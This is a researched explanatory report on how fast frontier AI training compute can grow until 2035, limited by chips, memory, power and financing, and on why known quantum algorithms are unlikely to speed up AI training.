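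If training runs grow fivefold a year while the supply of compute grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. This can continue for a while because the share is still tiny. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. If each ran at 35% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, together they could perform about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. GPT-6 Astra's training run used 0.5% of that.

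The share is so small because it is a product of three fractions:

run's share = developer's share of world compute × part used for research × part of research used for the final run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 11% of the world's operating total, and that it used about half of its compute that year for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Multiplying these three fractions again gives about 0.5% of the world's total, though the exact match is a coincidence, since the fractions come from different years.

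Each fraction can rise, but not far. The five leading developers together had about 38% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown 17-fold in two years, much faster than the world's. In an Epoch AI scenario, the top two developers start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, after which they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

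Research also competes with paying users for chips. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026. A developer that diverts chips to a giant training run therefore gives up revenue it may need to pay for those chips.

Spending less on experiments would make it harder for developers to find better methods and avoid wasting a large run. Two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, also put only 12% and 23% of their research compute budgets into final runs, according to Denain and Wu. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

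If a developer had 30% of the world's compute, used half of it for research and put half of that into one run, the run would get 7.5% of world compute, 14 times GPT-6 Astra's share. A share that doubled every year would grow that much in less than four years, so fivefold annual growth could last until about 2030. To sustain even fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

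Developers don't yet seem to be making training runs as large as they could. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025, while the largest known training run grew much more slowly. Unless the largest runs are secret, developers found better uses for the extra chips.

### How long a run can usefully last

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. But a run that has to finish by a given date must then start earlier, with older methods and chips. If methods improve by a factor a each year and chips by a factor h, a run of L years delivers effective compute in proportion to

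L × (a × h)^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 / (ln a + ln h). If methods improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is the same, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. It would be about 16 months at Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, and less than 5 months at Ho's guess of tenfold a year. Lengthening a run like Grok 4's from 102 days to 8.6 months would multiply its compute by about 2.6, a one-time gain equal to seven months of growth at fivefold a year.

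### Packaging, memory and wafers

The last step in making an AI chip is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts the processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon that holds the wiring between them. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of leading-edge wafers, according to Epoch AI.

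Packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and memory became the bottleneck. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out by May 2026, and the shortage should last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for the machines that print the circuits.

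Part of the problem is that newer chips need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

Wafers have been easier to get because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs. If the four designers took every leading-edge wafer, they could make about eight times as many chips from the same factories, provided that packaging and memory kept up. This reserve will shrink as AI takes a larger share, and Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Once the reserve ran out, chipmakers would have to build more factories.

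In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each chip would become 44% faster, which implies that total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The forecast has held up well, as the measured growth of 2.5-fold is in the upper half of that range. Factories can also increase output quickly when a design is ready. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was twice the previous quarter's total and more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

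### Electricity

Power has been less of an obstacle than Epoch AI expected in 2024. Its central forecast was that North America's AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, which implies about 8 by mid-2026. By then AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. Even if the worldwide figure was only 20 gigawatts, the American share would be well above the 8 gigawatts forecast.

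OpenAI's capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects to have more than 10 in 2027. That is as much as either of Epoch's own forecasts required for the largest training run of 2030, but OpenAI will spread it over many sites and need most of it for other work.

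Single sites are growing quickly too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, with more chips and better chips contributing equally. The record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division and has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one training run for nine months at 35% of peak speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, 13 times GPT-6 Astra's total. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in the same conditions.

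Newer chips also reduce the power that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need. Running at 35% of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 1.4 million of Nvidia's Rubin chips would finish it in nine months. They would need 3.4 gigawatts, at 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Finishing in a hundred days would take about 9 gigawatts.

A power plant costs far less than the AI data centre it supplies. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A gas plant of the same capacity costs about $0.9 billion, or $2.5 billion with carbon capture equipment, so building one would add only 2% to 7% to the cost of the data centre.

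Connecting a gigawatt-scale data centre to the grid can take longer than the roughly two years needed to build it. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for permission to connect, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, since a gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build. The United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, far more than the 6 or 10 gigawatts needed for one training run. Epoch AI thought that supplying more than about 100 gigawatts for AI would take an unprecedented effort.

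### Borrowing against future revenue

The hyperscalers expect to spend nearly $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. As of June 2026, the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion data-centre programme in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors led by Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of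 any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for the buildings, with partial guarantees from Google.

Epoch concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This is good evidence that lenders would back a young company's promises, but mostly when a richer company guarantees them. The guarantors also profit from selling the equipment, so if demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google could lose sales and have to pay out on their guarantees at the same time.

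The amounts have since become much larger. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a 2 November securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep providing money.

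Investors have become more nervous. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). In late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so problems in one area could spread more easily, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

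A fall in share prices doesn't cancel data centres that are already funded. Since a large site takes about two years to build, tighter financing in late 2026 would mainly reduce the compute available from about 2029. Nesov expected spending to level off around then if AI had not become a transformative commercial success.

Developers or governments may also slow growth deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and proposed letting the government block risky training.

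### Projections to 2030 and 2035

The table below starts from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026 and applies a constant growth rate for four and nine years. At the rental price that Epoch used for Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra's run would have cost about $0.9 billion. The costs are based on the assumption that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so spending stays the same in the last row, where compute grows at that rate.

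| Growth per year | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Cost | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6 × 10^29 | $120 billion | 2 × 10^33 | $50 trillion |
| 4-fold | 2 × 10^29 | $50 billion | 2 × 10^32 | $7 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 4 × 10^28 | $7 billion | 4 × 10^30 | $100 billion |
| 1.49-fold | 5 × 10^27 | $0.9 billion | 3 × 10^28 | $0.9 billion |

As a check, growth of 2.5 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would give 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030, close to the figure in the third row.

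On these figures, the compute used in the largest training run could grow fivefold a year until 2030. If the world's supply of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 2030 run would need about 9% of it. Fivefold growth cannot last until 2035, because the run that year would need almost three times the yearly output of all the world's AI chips and would cost nearly half of current world GDP. It would also far exceed the latency wall. If growth were fourfold a year, the 2035 run would still need more than a third of world compute.

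For a training run to grow 2.5-fold a year while using the same share of the computing supply, that supply must grow just as fast. If hyperscalers raised their spending by 70% every year, it would rise from about $700 billion in 2026 to nearly $6 trillion in 2030. That is around 5% of the world economy's current output, so 2.5-fold growth also depends on AI earning far more than it does now. If supply grew more slowly, a single run could still grow 2.5-fold a year for some time by taking a larger share.

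Growth that slows in stages seems more realistic than any constant rate. In one such path, training compute grows fourfold a year for two years while developers use up their spare capacity, 2.5-fold a year for the next two, and 1.49-fold a year after that because budgets stop rising. The largest run would then use about 9 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030 and 7 × 10^29 in 2035, when it would cost around $19 billion.

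If training compute grows at a constant fivefold a year, the largest runs reach 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 10^32 FLOP in 2033. At 2.5-fold growth they reach those sizes in 2029 and 2039, and at 1.49-fold growth in 2032 and 2055. On the path where growth slows in stages, they reach 10^32 FLOP in about 2048. If a developer has kept secret a run three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, the dates are a little over a year earlier at 2.5-fold growth and almost three years earlier at 1.49-fold growth.

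## Whether a quantum computer could speed up AI training

A slowdown in compute growth would give quantum computers time to contribute, provided they could speed up training. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Its input is trillions of words of ordinary text, and its output is a long list of ordinary numbers. For related calculations, some quantum algorithms reduce the number of steps to roughly its square root, and a few could make exponentially larger savings. But each step on a quantum computer is very slow, and the exponential savings depend on conditions that today's models don't meet.

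### Grover's search

Most quadratic speedups build on a method that Lov Grover described in 1996 in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*. Suppose that exactly one of N possible answers is right, and that a program can only test whether a given answer is the right one. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 tests on average. A quantum computer starts by giving every answer the same amplitude, 1/√N. It then repeatedly runs the test, which reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude, and replaces each amplitude with twice the average amplitude minus its current value.

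With four answers, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the right answer's amplitude gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, whose average is 1/4, so the second operation produces 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the search finds the answer after one test. With more answers, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right amplitude, and the search takes about 0.79√N rounds. For a million answers, that is 785 tests instead of 500,000. Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that no quantum algorithm can do better if it can only test answers.

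Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which way to adjust every parameter, so training is not a search of this kind. It routinely trains models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Suppose a developer instead used Grover's method to find the best values for just 100 parameters, each either 0 or 1. There would be 2^100 combinations, and the search would take about 9 × 10^14 tests, or 2,800 years at 10,000 tests a second.

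Developers search for good hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training starts, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, a survey of quantum algorithms for deep learning, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) estimated that a quantum computer would be worth using only for a search of about 10^24 settings. The largest such search they knew of had tried several hundred. Grover's method also fails easily if the test gives slightly random results, as training runs usually do.

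### The break-even time

Suppose an ordinary machine needs N steps and does a steps per second, while a quantum computer needs √N steps and does b per second:

ordinary time = N / a

quantum time = √N / b

The quantum computer is faster only if √N is greater than a/b. A calculation of that size takes it a/b² seconds, so it wins only on runs longer than

break-even time = a / b²

If a future quantum computer ran at an illustrative speed of 10^4 steps per second, its break-even time against one chip that does 10^15 steps per second would be 10^7 seconds, or about four months. Against a cluster of 100,000 such chips, it would be 10^12 seconds, or about 30,000 years. The break-even time is inversely proportional to the square of the quantum computer's speed, so making the quantum computer ten times faster would cut the break-even time a hundredfold.

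Published estimates use different rates but reach similar conclusions. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one basic logic operation on error-corrected superconducting qubits would take about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip does the equivalent in less than a nanosecond. For a very simple step of 100 such operations, the quantum computer would break even with a single processor core after 2.4 hours, but with 3,000 cores only after about a year. Correcting the quantum computer's errors would probably take thousands of ordinary cores.

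They also examined a more realistic case, simulated annealing, which looks for good solutions by making random changes and keeping mostly the helpful ones. The known quantum speedup for it is at best quadratic. The other rows show what larger speedups would achieve.

| Speedup | Against 1 core | Against 1,000 cores | Against 1 million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (N steps become √N) | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
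| Cubic (N steps become the cube root of N) | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic (N steps become the fourth root of N) | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares ordinary chips with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per operation. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers would take 200 sequential operations and about 470 qubits, so the quantum computer could run 21 multipliers at once and do about 10,500 multiplications a second. A specialised ordinary chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100 could do 5.5 × 10^14 a second. By the formula above, the break-even time is about two months if each step is a single multiplication.

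A step in training takes far more than that. If each step takes m multiplications, both machines do 1/m as many steps per second, and the break-even time becomes m times longer. Testing one setting of Llama 3.1's weights on a single token takes about 4 × 10^11 multiplications, so the break-even time would be about 2 × 10^18 seconds, more than four times the age of the universe.

Sharing a search among many machines speeds up quantum computers less than ordinary chips. Ten thousand ordinary chips finish 10,000 times as fast as one, but 10,000 quantum computers finish only 100 times as fast as one. This is because a quantum computer's search time falls only with the square root of the number of answers, and each machine has a ten-thousandth of them to search. Zalka proved that no way of dividing the work avoids this loss. To bring the 30,000-year break-even time back to four months, a developer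 would need 100,000 quantum computers, one for every chip in the cluster.

Babbush and colleagues concluded that quantum computers need more than a quadratic speedup to be practical. Hoefler and colleagues reached the same conclusion and listed many current proposals for training machine-learning models among the uses unlikely to be practical.

### Multiplying matrices

Quantum algorithms can also multiply matrices in fewer steps. The best general method that Gundlach and colleagues found takes about n²/ε steps for two n-by-n matrices, where ε is the allowed error, compared with 2n³ for the textbook method. For Llama 3.1's matrices, where n is 16,384, that would reduce the number of steps by a factor of at most about 33,000, and by far less if the answer has to be accurate.

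This saving is much too small to offset the higher price of quantum operations. At 2025 rental prices, a dollar bought about 10^18 operations on Nvidia H100s but only about 10^5 logical operations on a quantum processor, after allowing for error correction, so each quantum operation cost about 10^13 times as much. Even with a generous error allowance, the matrices would need about 5 × 10^12 rows and columns before the quantum method became cheaper. If ordinary computers could use the new n^2.25 method efficiently, the matrices would need about 10^52.

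Other parts of a neural network have the same problem. In a Transformer, attention compares every token with every other, which takes about N² comparisons for a text of N tokens. A quantum algorithm can reduce this to about N^1.5 if only a few of the comparisons matter. For a million tokens, that is a thousandfold saving, far too small to offset a 10^13-fold disadvantage.

Another proposed quantum method estimates the sum of a neuron's inputs instead of calculating it exactly. This saves more steps when each neuron has more inputs (around 16,000 in Llama 3.1), but the number of steps the method needs grows faster than the number of training examples. If each of the model's 15.6 trillion training tokens counts as an example, the quantum method would take more steps than ordinary training.

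### Exponential speedups for linear equations

An exponential speedup could overcome even a 10^13-fold disadvantage. Most proposals for getting one in machine learning build on the algorithm in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008). The algorithm applies to N equations in N unknowns, written as Ax = b, where A is a matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the list of unknowns. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to write down x. The quantum algorithm stores a list of N numbers as the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so 40 qubits are enough to store a trillion unknowns.

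To solve the equations, the algorithm uses the fact that a matrix of the right kind only stretches or shrinks a list along certain directions. Suppose A doubles everything along one direction and halves everything along another, and b has components of 3 and 5 in those directions. Then x has components of 1.5 and 10. The algorithm finds all the stretching factors in superposition and divides each component by its own factor. This last operation sometimes fails, but an extra qubit shows whether it worked. The number of steps is roughly

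steps ≈ log N × s² × κ² / ε

where s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, κ is the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest, and ε is the error. A standard ordinary method takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps.

With s = 10, κ = 100, ε = 0.01 and the illustrative speeds used earlier, one ordinary chip solves a trillion equations in half a second, while the quantum computer takes four or five days. At 10^18 equations, both take about a week. At 10^24, the chip takes about 15,000 years and the quantum computer nine days. The calculation leaves out constant factors, but it shows that an exponential speedup can overcome almost any difference in hardware speed if the problem is large enough.

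This speedup requires a sparse matrix (mostly zeros) whose stretching factors don't differ too much. The computer must also prepare b quickly and produce the entries of A on demand, and the user must want only a summary of x. Measuring the qubits doesn't reveal all the amplitudes, and Harrow and colleagues noted that reading out every number in x would take at least N runs. That would remove the speedup for a developer who wants a full set of trained weights.

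### Getting data in

Even if those 10^18 equations had only ten nonzero entries each, a computer would have to load 10^19 numbers unless a formula could generate them. Hoefler and colleagues imagined a future quantum computer that could read a billion bits a second, 10,000 times fewer than an ordinary chip. At 16 bits per number, it would take about 5,000 years to load the equations. The researchers therefore expect quantum computers to be useful for problems that need a lot of computing but little data, such as simulating molecules, whereas training a language model needs a lot of both.

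At 17 bits per token, that machine could read Llama 3.1's training text once in about three days. But a quantum algorithm usually has to read the data many times in superposition, and each read has to involve every item. A million reads would take more than 8,000 years.

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would let a quantum computer look up many items at once in superposition. In the leading design, the signal passes through a tree of switches. A memory of N items needs about N switches, but only about log N of them have to act in each lookup. Correcting errors in all N would remove that advantage. Without error correction, Grover's search would need switches many orders of magnitude more reliable than today's quantum gates. Algorithms for linear equations read the data far less often and could tolerate more errors. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that such limits might restrict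 some algorithms to about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) items.

A trillion items might be enough to help with sorting training data, which developers group by similarity to remove duplicates and choose useful text. The quantum clustering algorithm q-means takes a time that barely depends on the number of documents, but it needs QRAM and data that fall into clear groups. Clustering already takes little compute on conventional chips. Comparing 10 billion documents with 10,000 groups, using 1,000 numbers to describe each document, takes about 10^17 operations, which one accelerator can do in a few minutes.

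### Advantages that ordinary algorithms removed

An algorithm that assumes fast access to data can seem more powerful than it is. In 2016 researchers proposed a quantum algorithm for recommending products that appeared to be exponentially faster than any ordinary one. Two years later Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm with a similar speedup over earlier ordinary algorithms.

The quantum algorithm assumed that the customers' ratings were already in a special data structure. Tang realised that the same structure would let an ordinary computer sample ratings at random, favouring larger ones. Because a few underlying tastes explain most of the ratings, a fairly small sample is enough to make good recommendations. Researchers then found similar algorithms for ordinary computers to match several other quantum proposals, including one for finding the main patterns in a dataset. *Hybrid Quantum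 Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that a real quantum advantage is likely only for data with the right structure.

Tang's approach works for data that a few patterns can describe, so it doesn't remove every exponential speedup. Harrow and colleagues showed that if an ordinary algorithm could solve sparse linear equations in general as fast as a quantum one, ordinary computers could efficiently simulate any quantum computer, which most researchers consider impossible. The quantum advantage on these equations is therefore probably real, but it applies to training only if training can be written as such equations.

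### Barren plateaus

Some researchers want to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit whose operations have adjustable angles. An ordinary computer changes the angles to improve the circuit's measured output. Such circuits can run on today's quantum computers without error correction, and researchers have tried many of them.

Quantum circuits with adjustable angles are often very hard to train. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large random circuits, changing one angle has almost no effect on the output, a problem they called barren plateaus. The typical effect shrinks exponentially, to about 2^(−n/2) for n qubits. Each measurement gives a random result, and the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting the effect takes about 2^n of them. For 50 qubits, that is about 10^15 measurements. At 10,000 a second,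 finding out which way to change a single angle would take more than 3,000 years.

Error correction does not solve this problem, because plateaus occur even in a perfect quantum computer. Researchers can avoid them by restricting the circuit or choosing its starting angles carefully, but the resulting circuits are often simple enough for ordinary computers to simulate. Quantum circuits also lack an equivalent of the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments for all of an ordinary network's weights in about twice the time it takes to run the network. The backward pass reuses intermediate results, but a quantum computer cannot copy its intermediate states. The usual method runs the circuit separately for each angle, which would be infeasible for a model with a trillion parameters.

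Gundlach and colleagues cite benchmarks in which quantum circuits had little or no advantage over ordinary models. The tests used small circuits because ordinary computers can't simulate large ones, so the results don't prove that larger circuits would also lack an advantage.

### The best case for quantum training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to speed up the training of ordinary neural networks, in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*. They turned gradient descent into a set of linear equations that a quantum computer could solve. Gradient descent is not linear, because each adjustment depends on products of weights, so their method treats every product as a new unknown.

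Suppose a model has one weight, u, and each training step changes it to 0.9u + 0.1u². Let v stand for u². After a step, v is exactly 0.81u² + 0.18u³ + 0.01u⁴. If the method drops the last two terms, u becomes 0.9u + 0.1v and v becomes 0.81v, and both rules are linear. Starting from u = 0.5, two steps give 0.448 instead of the correct 0.450. Adding a variable for u³ would make the result more accurate. A model with many weights has a huge number of products of weights, but the number of qubits grows only with the logarithm of that number. The method then combines all the training steps into one set of linear equations and solves them together.

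Liu and colleagues proved that the time needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the model's size, and in proportion to the number of training steps or its square. The proof's three main conditions are that the model is sparse, each step is small, and training is "dissipative", which means that errors shrink from one step to the next. Errors shrink in the example because 0.9 is less than 1.

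The researchers had no quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm, so they used ordinary computers to check whether real networks meet its conditions. They took an image-recognition network with 7 million parameters, kept the largest 10% of its weights and continued training. Errors shrank at first but later grew exponentially. To address this, they read out the weights every 100 steps and reloaded them, which temporarily reduced accuracy. For a network with 103 million parameters, they checked only the starting point.

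The method starts from a network that ordinary computers have already trained, so it doesn't cover the most expensive part of training today's models. The researchers acknowledged that it is harder to see how a quantum computer could help with that earlier stage. They expect large language models to behave like their image networks, but they haven't shown this.

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long the method would take. The table shows when the quantum computer would become faster than a classical one if only 100 weights were nonzero, however large the model.

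| What the comparison includes | Parameters at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 10^3 | 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) |
| Loading and reading out as well | 10^6 | 10^19 seconds (300 billion years) |
| All of training, against ordinary gradient descent | 10^21 | More than 10^20 seconds (3 trillion years) |

Reading out the weights takes so much computation because measurement destroys the quantum state. Recovering 100 weights to within 1% takes about 10 billion copies of the state, and each copy requires solving the equations again. The number of copies grows with the cube of the number of nonzero weights. When Wolf and colleagues assumed that 10% of the weights were nonzero, as in Liu's experiments, the quantum computer never caught up once they included readout.

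The other obstacle is setting up the equations. An ordinary computer first has to calculate the gradient, the list of adjustments for all the weights, which takes time in proportion to the model's size. Ordinary training calculates a gradient at each of the 100 steps, while the quantum method calculates one only once, so the quantum method would be at most about 100 times as fast even if the quantum part took no time.

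These times come from a rough model that used a slow version of the equation solver. A better solver or a faster way to read out the weights could reduce the times greatly. But the model's assumed speeds strongly favoured the quantum computer, which did 100 million operations a second while the ordinary processor did only a billion. With an accelerator that does 10^15 operations a second, the break-even size would rise from 10^21 parameters to about 10^27.

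### Learning from ordinary data with little memory

In April 2026, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues reported a stronger result on ordinary data. Their paper, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, proves that a small quantum computer can do some kinds of machine learning with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer would need. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, the proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

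The method avoids QRAM by using each piece of data once and then discarding it. Suppose there are 1,000 items, each labelled 0 or 1, and an algorithm needs to reverse the amplitude of every item labelled 1, which means rotating it by 180 degrees. The computer receives a million randomly chosen items, and whenever one labelled 1 arrives, it rotates that item's amplitude by 0.18 degrees. Each item arrives about 1,000 times, so the rotations for each item labelled 1 add up to about 180 degrees.

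An algorithm that consults the data Q times needs about Q² times as many samples as one that consults the data once. To search N items, Grover's search consults the data about √N times, so it would need on the order of N² samples, which is worse than checking every item once. The method is therefore useful only for algorithms with a speedup larger than quadratic.

Zhao and colleagues proved the memory advantage for solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes and finding the main pattern in a dataset. In simulations with film reviews and single-cell genetic data, they estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. If the data keep changing, an ordinary computer with too little memory also needs vastly more samples.

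However, the speed advantage disappears if the ordinary computer has enough memory to hold the data. Its running time then grows at about the same rate as the quantum computer's, and it may be faster in practice. AI developers have enough memory. Llama 3.1's training text, at about 33 terabytes, would fit in the memory of about 110 Nvidia Rubin chips. The proof also applies only to simple models that draw one straight boundary between two classes, not to neural networks with many layers.

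*Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with many layers, but only how to run them after training. If a quantum computer has fast access to both the inputs and the weights, the running time depends on the logarithm of the input's size, raised to a power that grows with the number of layers. This could save an enormous amount of time for a shallow network with a huge input, but the running time multiplies with every added layer. Even a factor of 2 per layer would multiply it by about 10^29 over the 96 layers of GPT-3. With fast access to the weights alone, the speedup is quartic, and with fast access to neither, it is quadratic and applies only to certain shallow networks.

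Faster running would help reasoning training, but the models in use are deep, and the larger speedups need something like QRAM.

### More compute or a new kind of AI

Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argued in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that quantum computing is unlikely to matter as a source of new ideas about AI, apart from any speedup it gives existing methods. They considered whether researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the right goals need to understand quantum computing, and concluded that those researchers can mostly treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator".

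An ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can if it has exponentially more time. Quantum algorithms had found faster solutions to problems that people had already defined precisely, but Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which quantum computing had shown researchers how to define a problem. For these reasons, they expected quantum computing to act like a sudden increase in compute. No known quantum algorithm would provide such an increase for training today's models.

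Treating quantum computing as extra compute is a simplification, because a faster GPU speeds up nearly every AI method while a quantum computer would speed up only a few. Sevilla and Moreno acknowledged that this difference might affect which AI designs succeed. For example, quantum computing might make brute-force search practical, which they worried could lead to less transparent systems. They also pointed out that reading a quantum computer's state while it is running disturbs it, so developers would find it harder to monitor an AI that used one.

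Researchers may still discover a better algorithm. Deep learning advanced largely through experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues note that large quantum computers would let researchers test ideas that they cannot simulate now. To help with training, a new algorithm would need to offer much more than a quadratic speedup, work with dense models and ordinary data, and output a full set of weights.

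## When quantum computers could matter for AI

If researchers found a quantum algorithm that sped up AI training, they would still need a machine that could run it. The leading quantum computers of late 2026 have roughly 100 to 150 physical qubits, and errors usually ruin programs longer than one or two thousand operations. Several companies plan to build much larger, error-corrected machines by about 2029.

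### Logical qubits in 2026

A logical qubit spreads one qubit's information over many physical qubits, which the computer checks for errors in repeated rounds. Adding physical qubits lets it correct more errors but also gives it more parts that can fail. The extra qubits help only if the physical error rate, p, is below a threshold, p_th:

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_th)^((d + 1) / 2)

Here d is the distance of the error-correcting code, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without being detected. Each time d rises by 2, the logical error rate falls by a factor of p_th / p.

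Google's Willow chip, which uses superconducting circuits, combined 101 physical qubits into a distance-7 logical qubit that made 1.4 errors per thousand rounds, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026). Each increase in distance cut errors 2.14-fold. Quantinuum's Helios machine, which uses electrically charged atoms as qubits, is much more accurate. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, report a distance-7 logical qubit on Helios that used 73 physical qubits and made about 5 errors per million rounds. Each increase in distance cut errors about 12-fold. If these trends continued, a logical qubit with at most one error per million rounds would need about 1,460 physical qubits on a machine like Willow and 121 on one like Helios. Helios has 98 physical qubits. Its error rate is uncertain by about a factor of two because it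 comes from three failures in 29,000 runs.

Both experiments only stored information. Lavasani and colleagues also tested operations on pairs of smaller logical qubits and found about 7 errors per 100,000 operations, compared with 95 on bare physical qubits. These were Clifford operations, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. A quantum speedup needs at least one other kind of operation, usually the T gate. To apply T gates, the computer has to prepare "magic states" and interpret its error checks while the program runs. The researchers had not yet prepared magic states with this code, and they interpreted the error checks only after the program had run.

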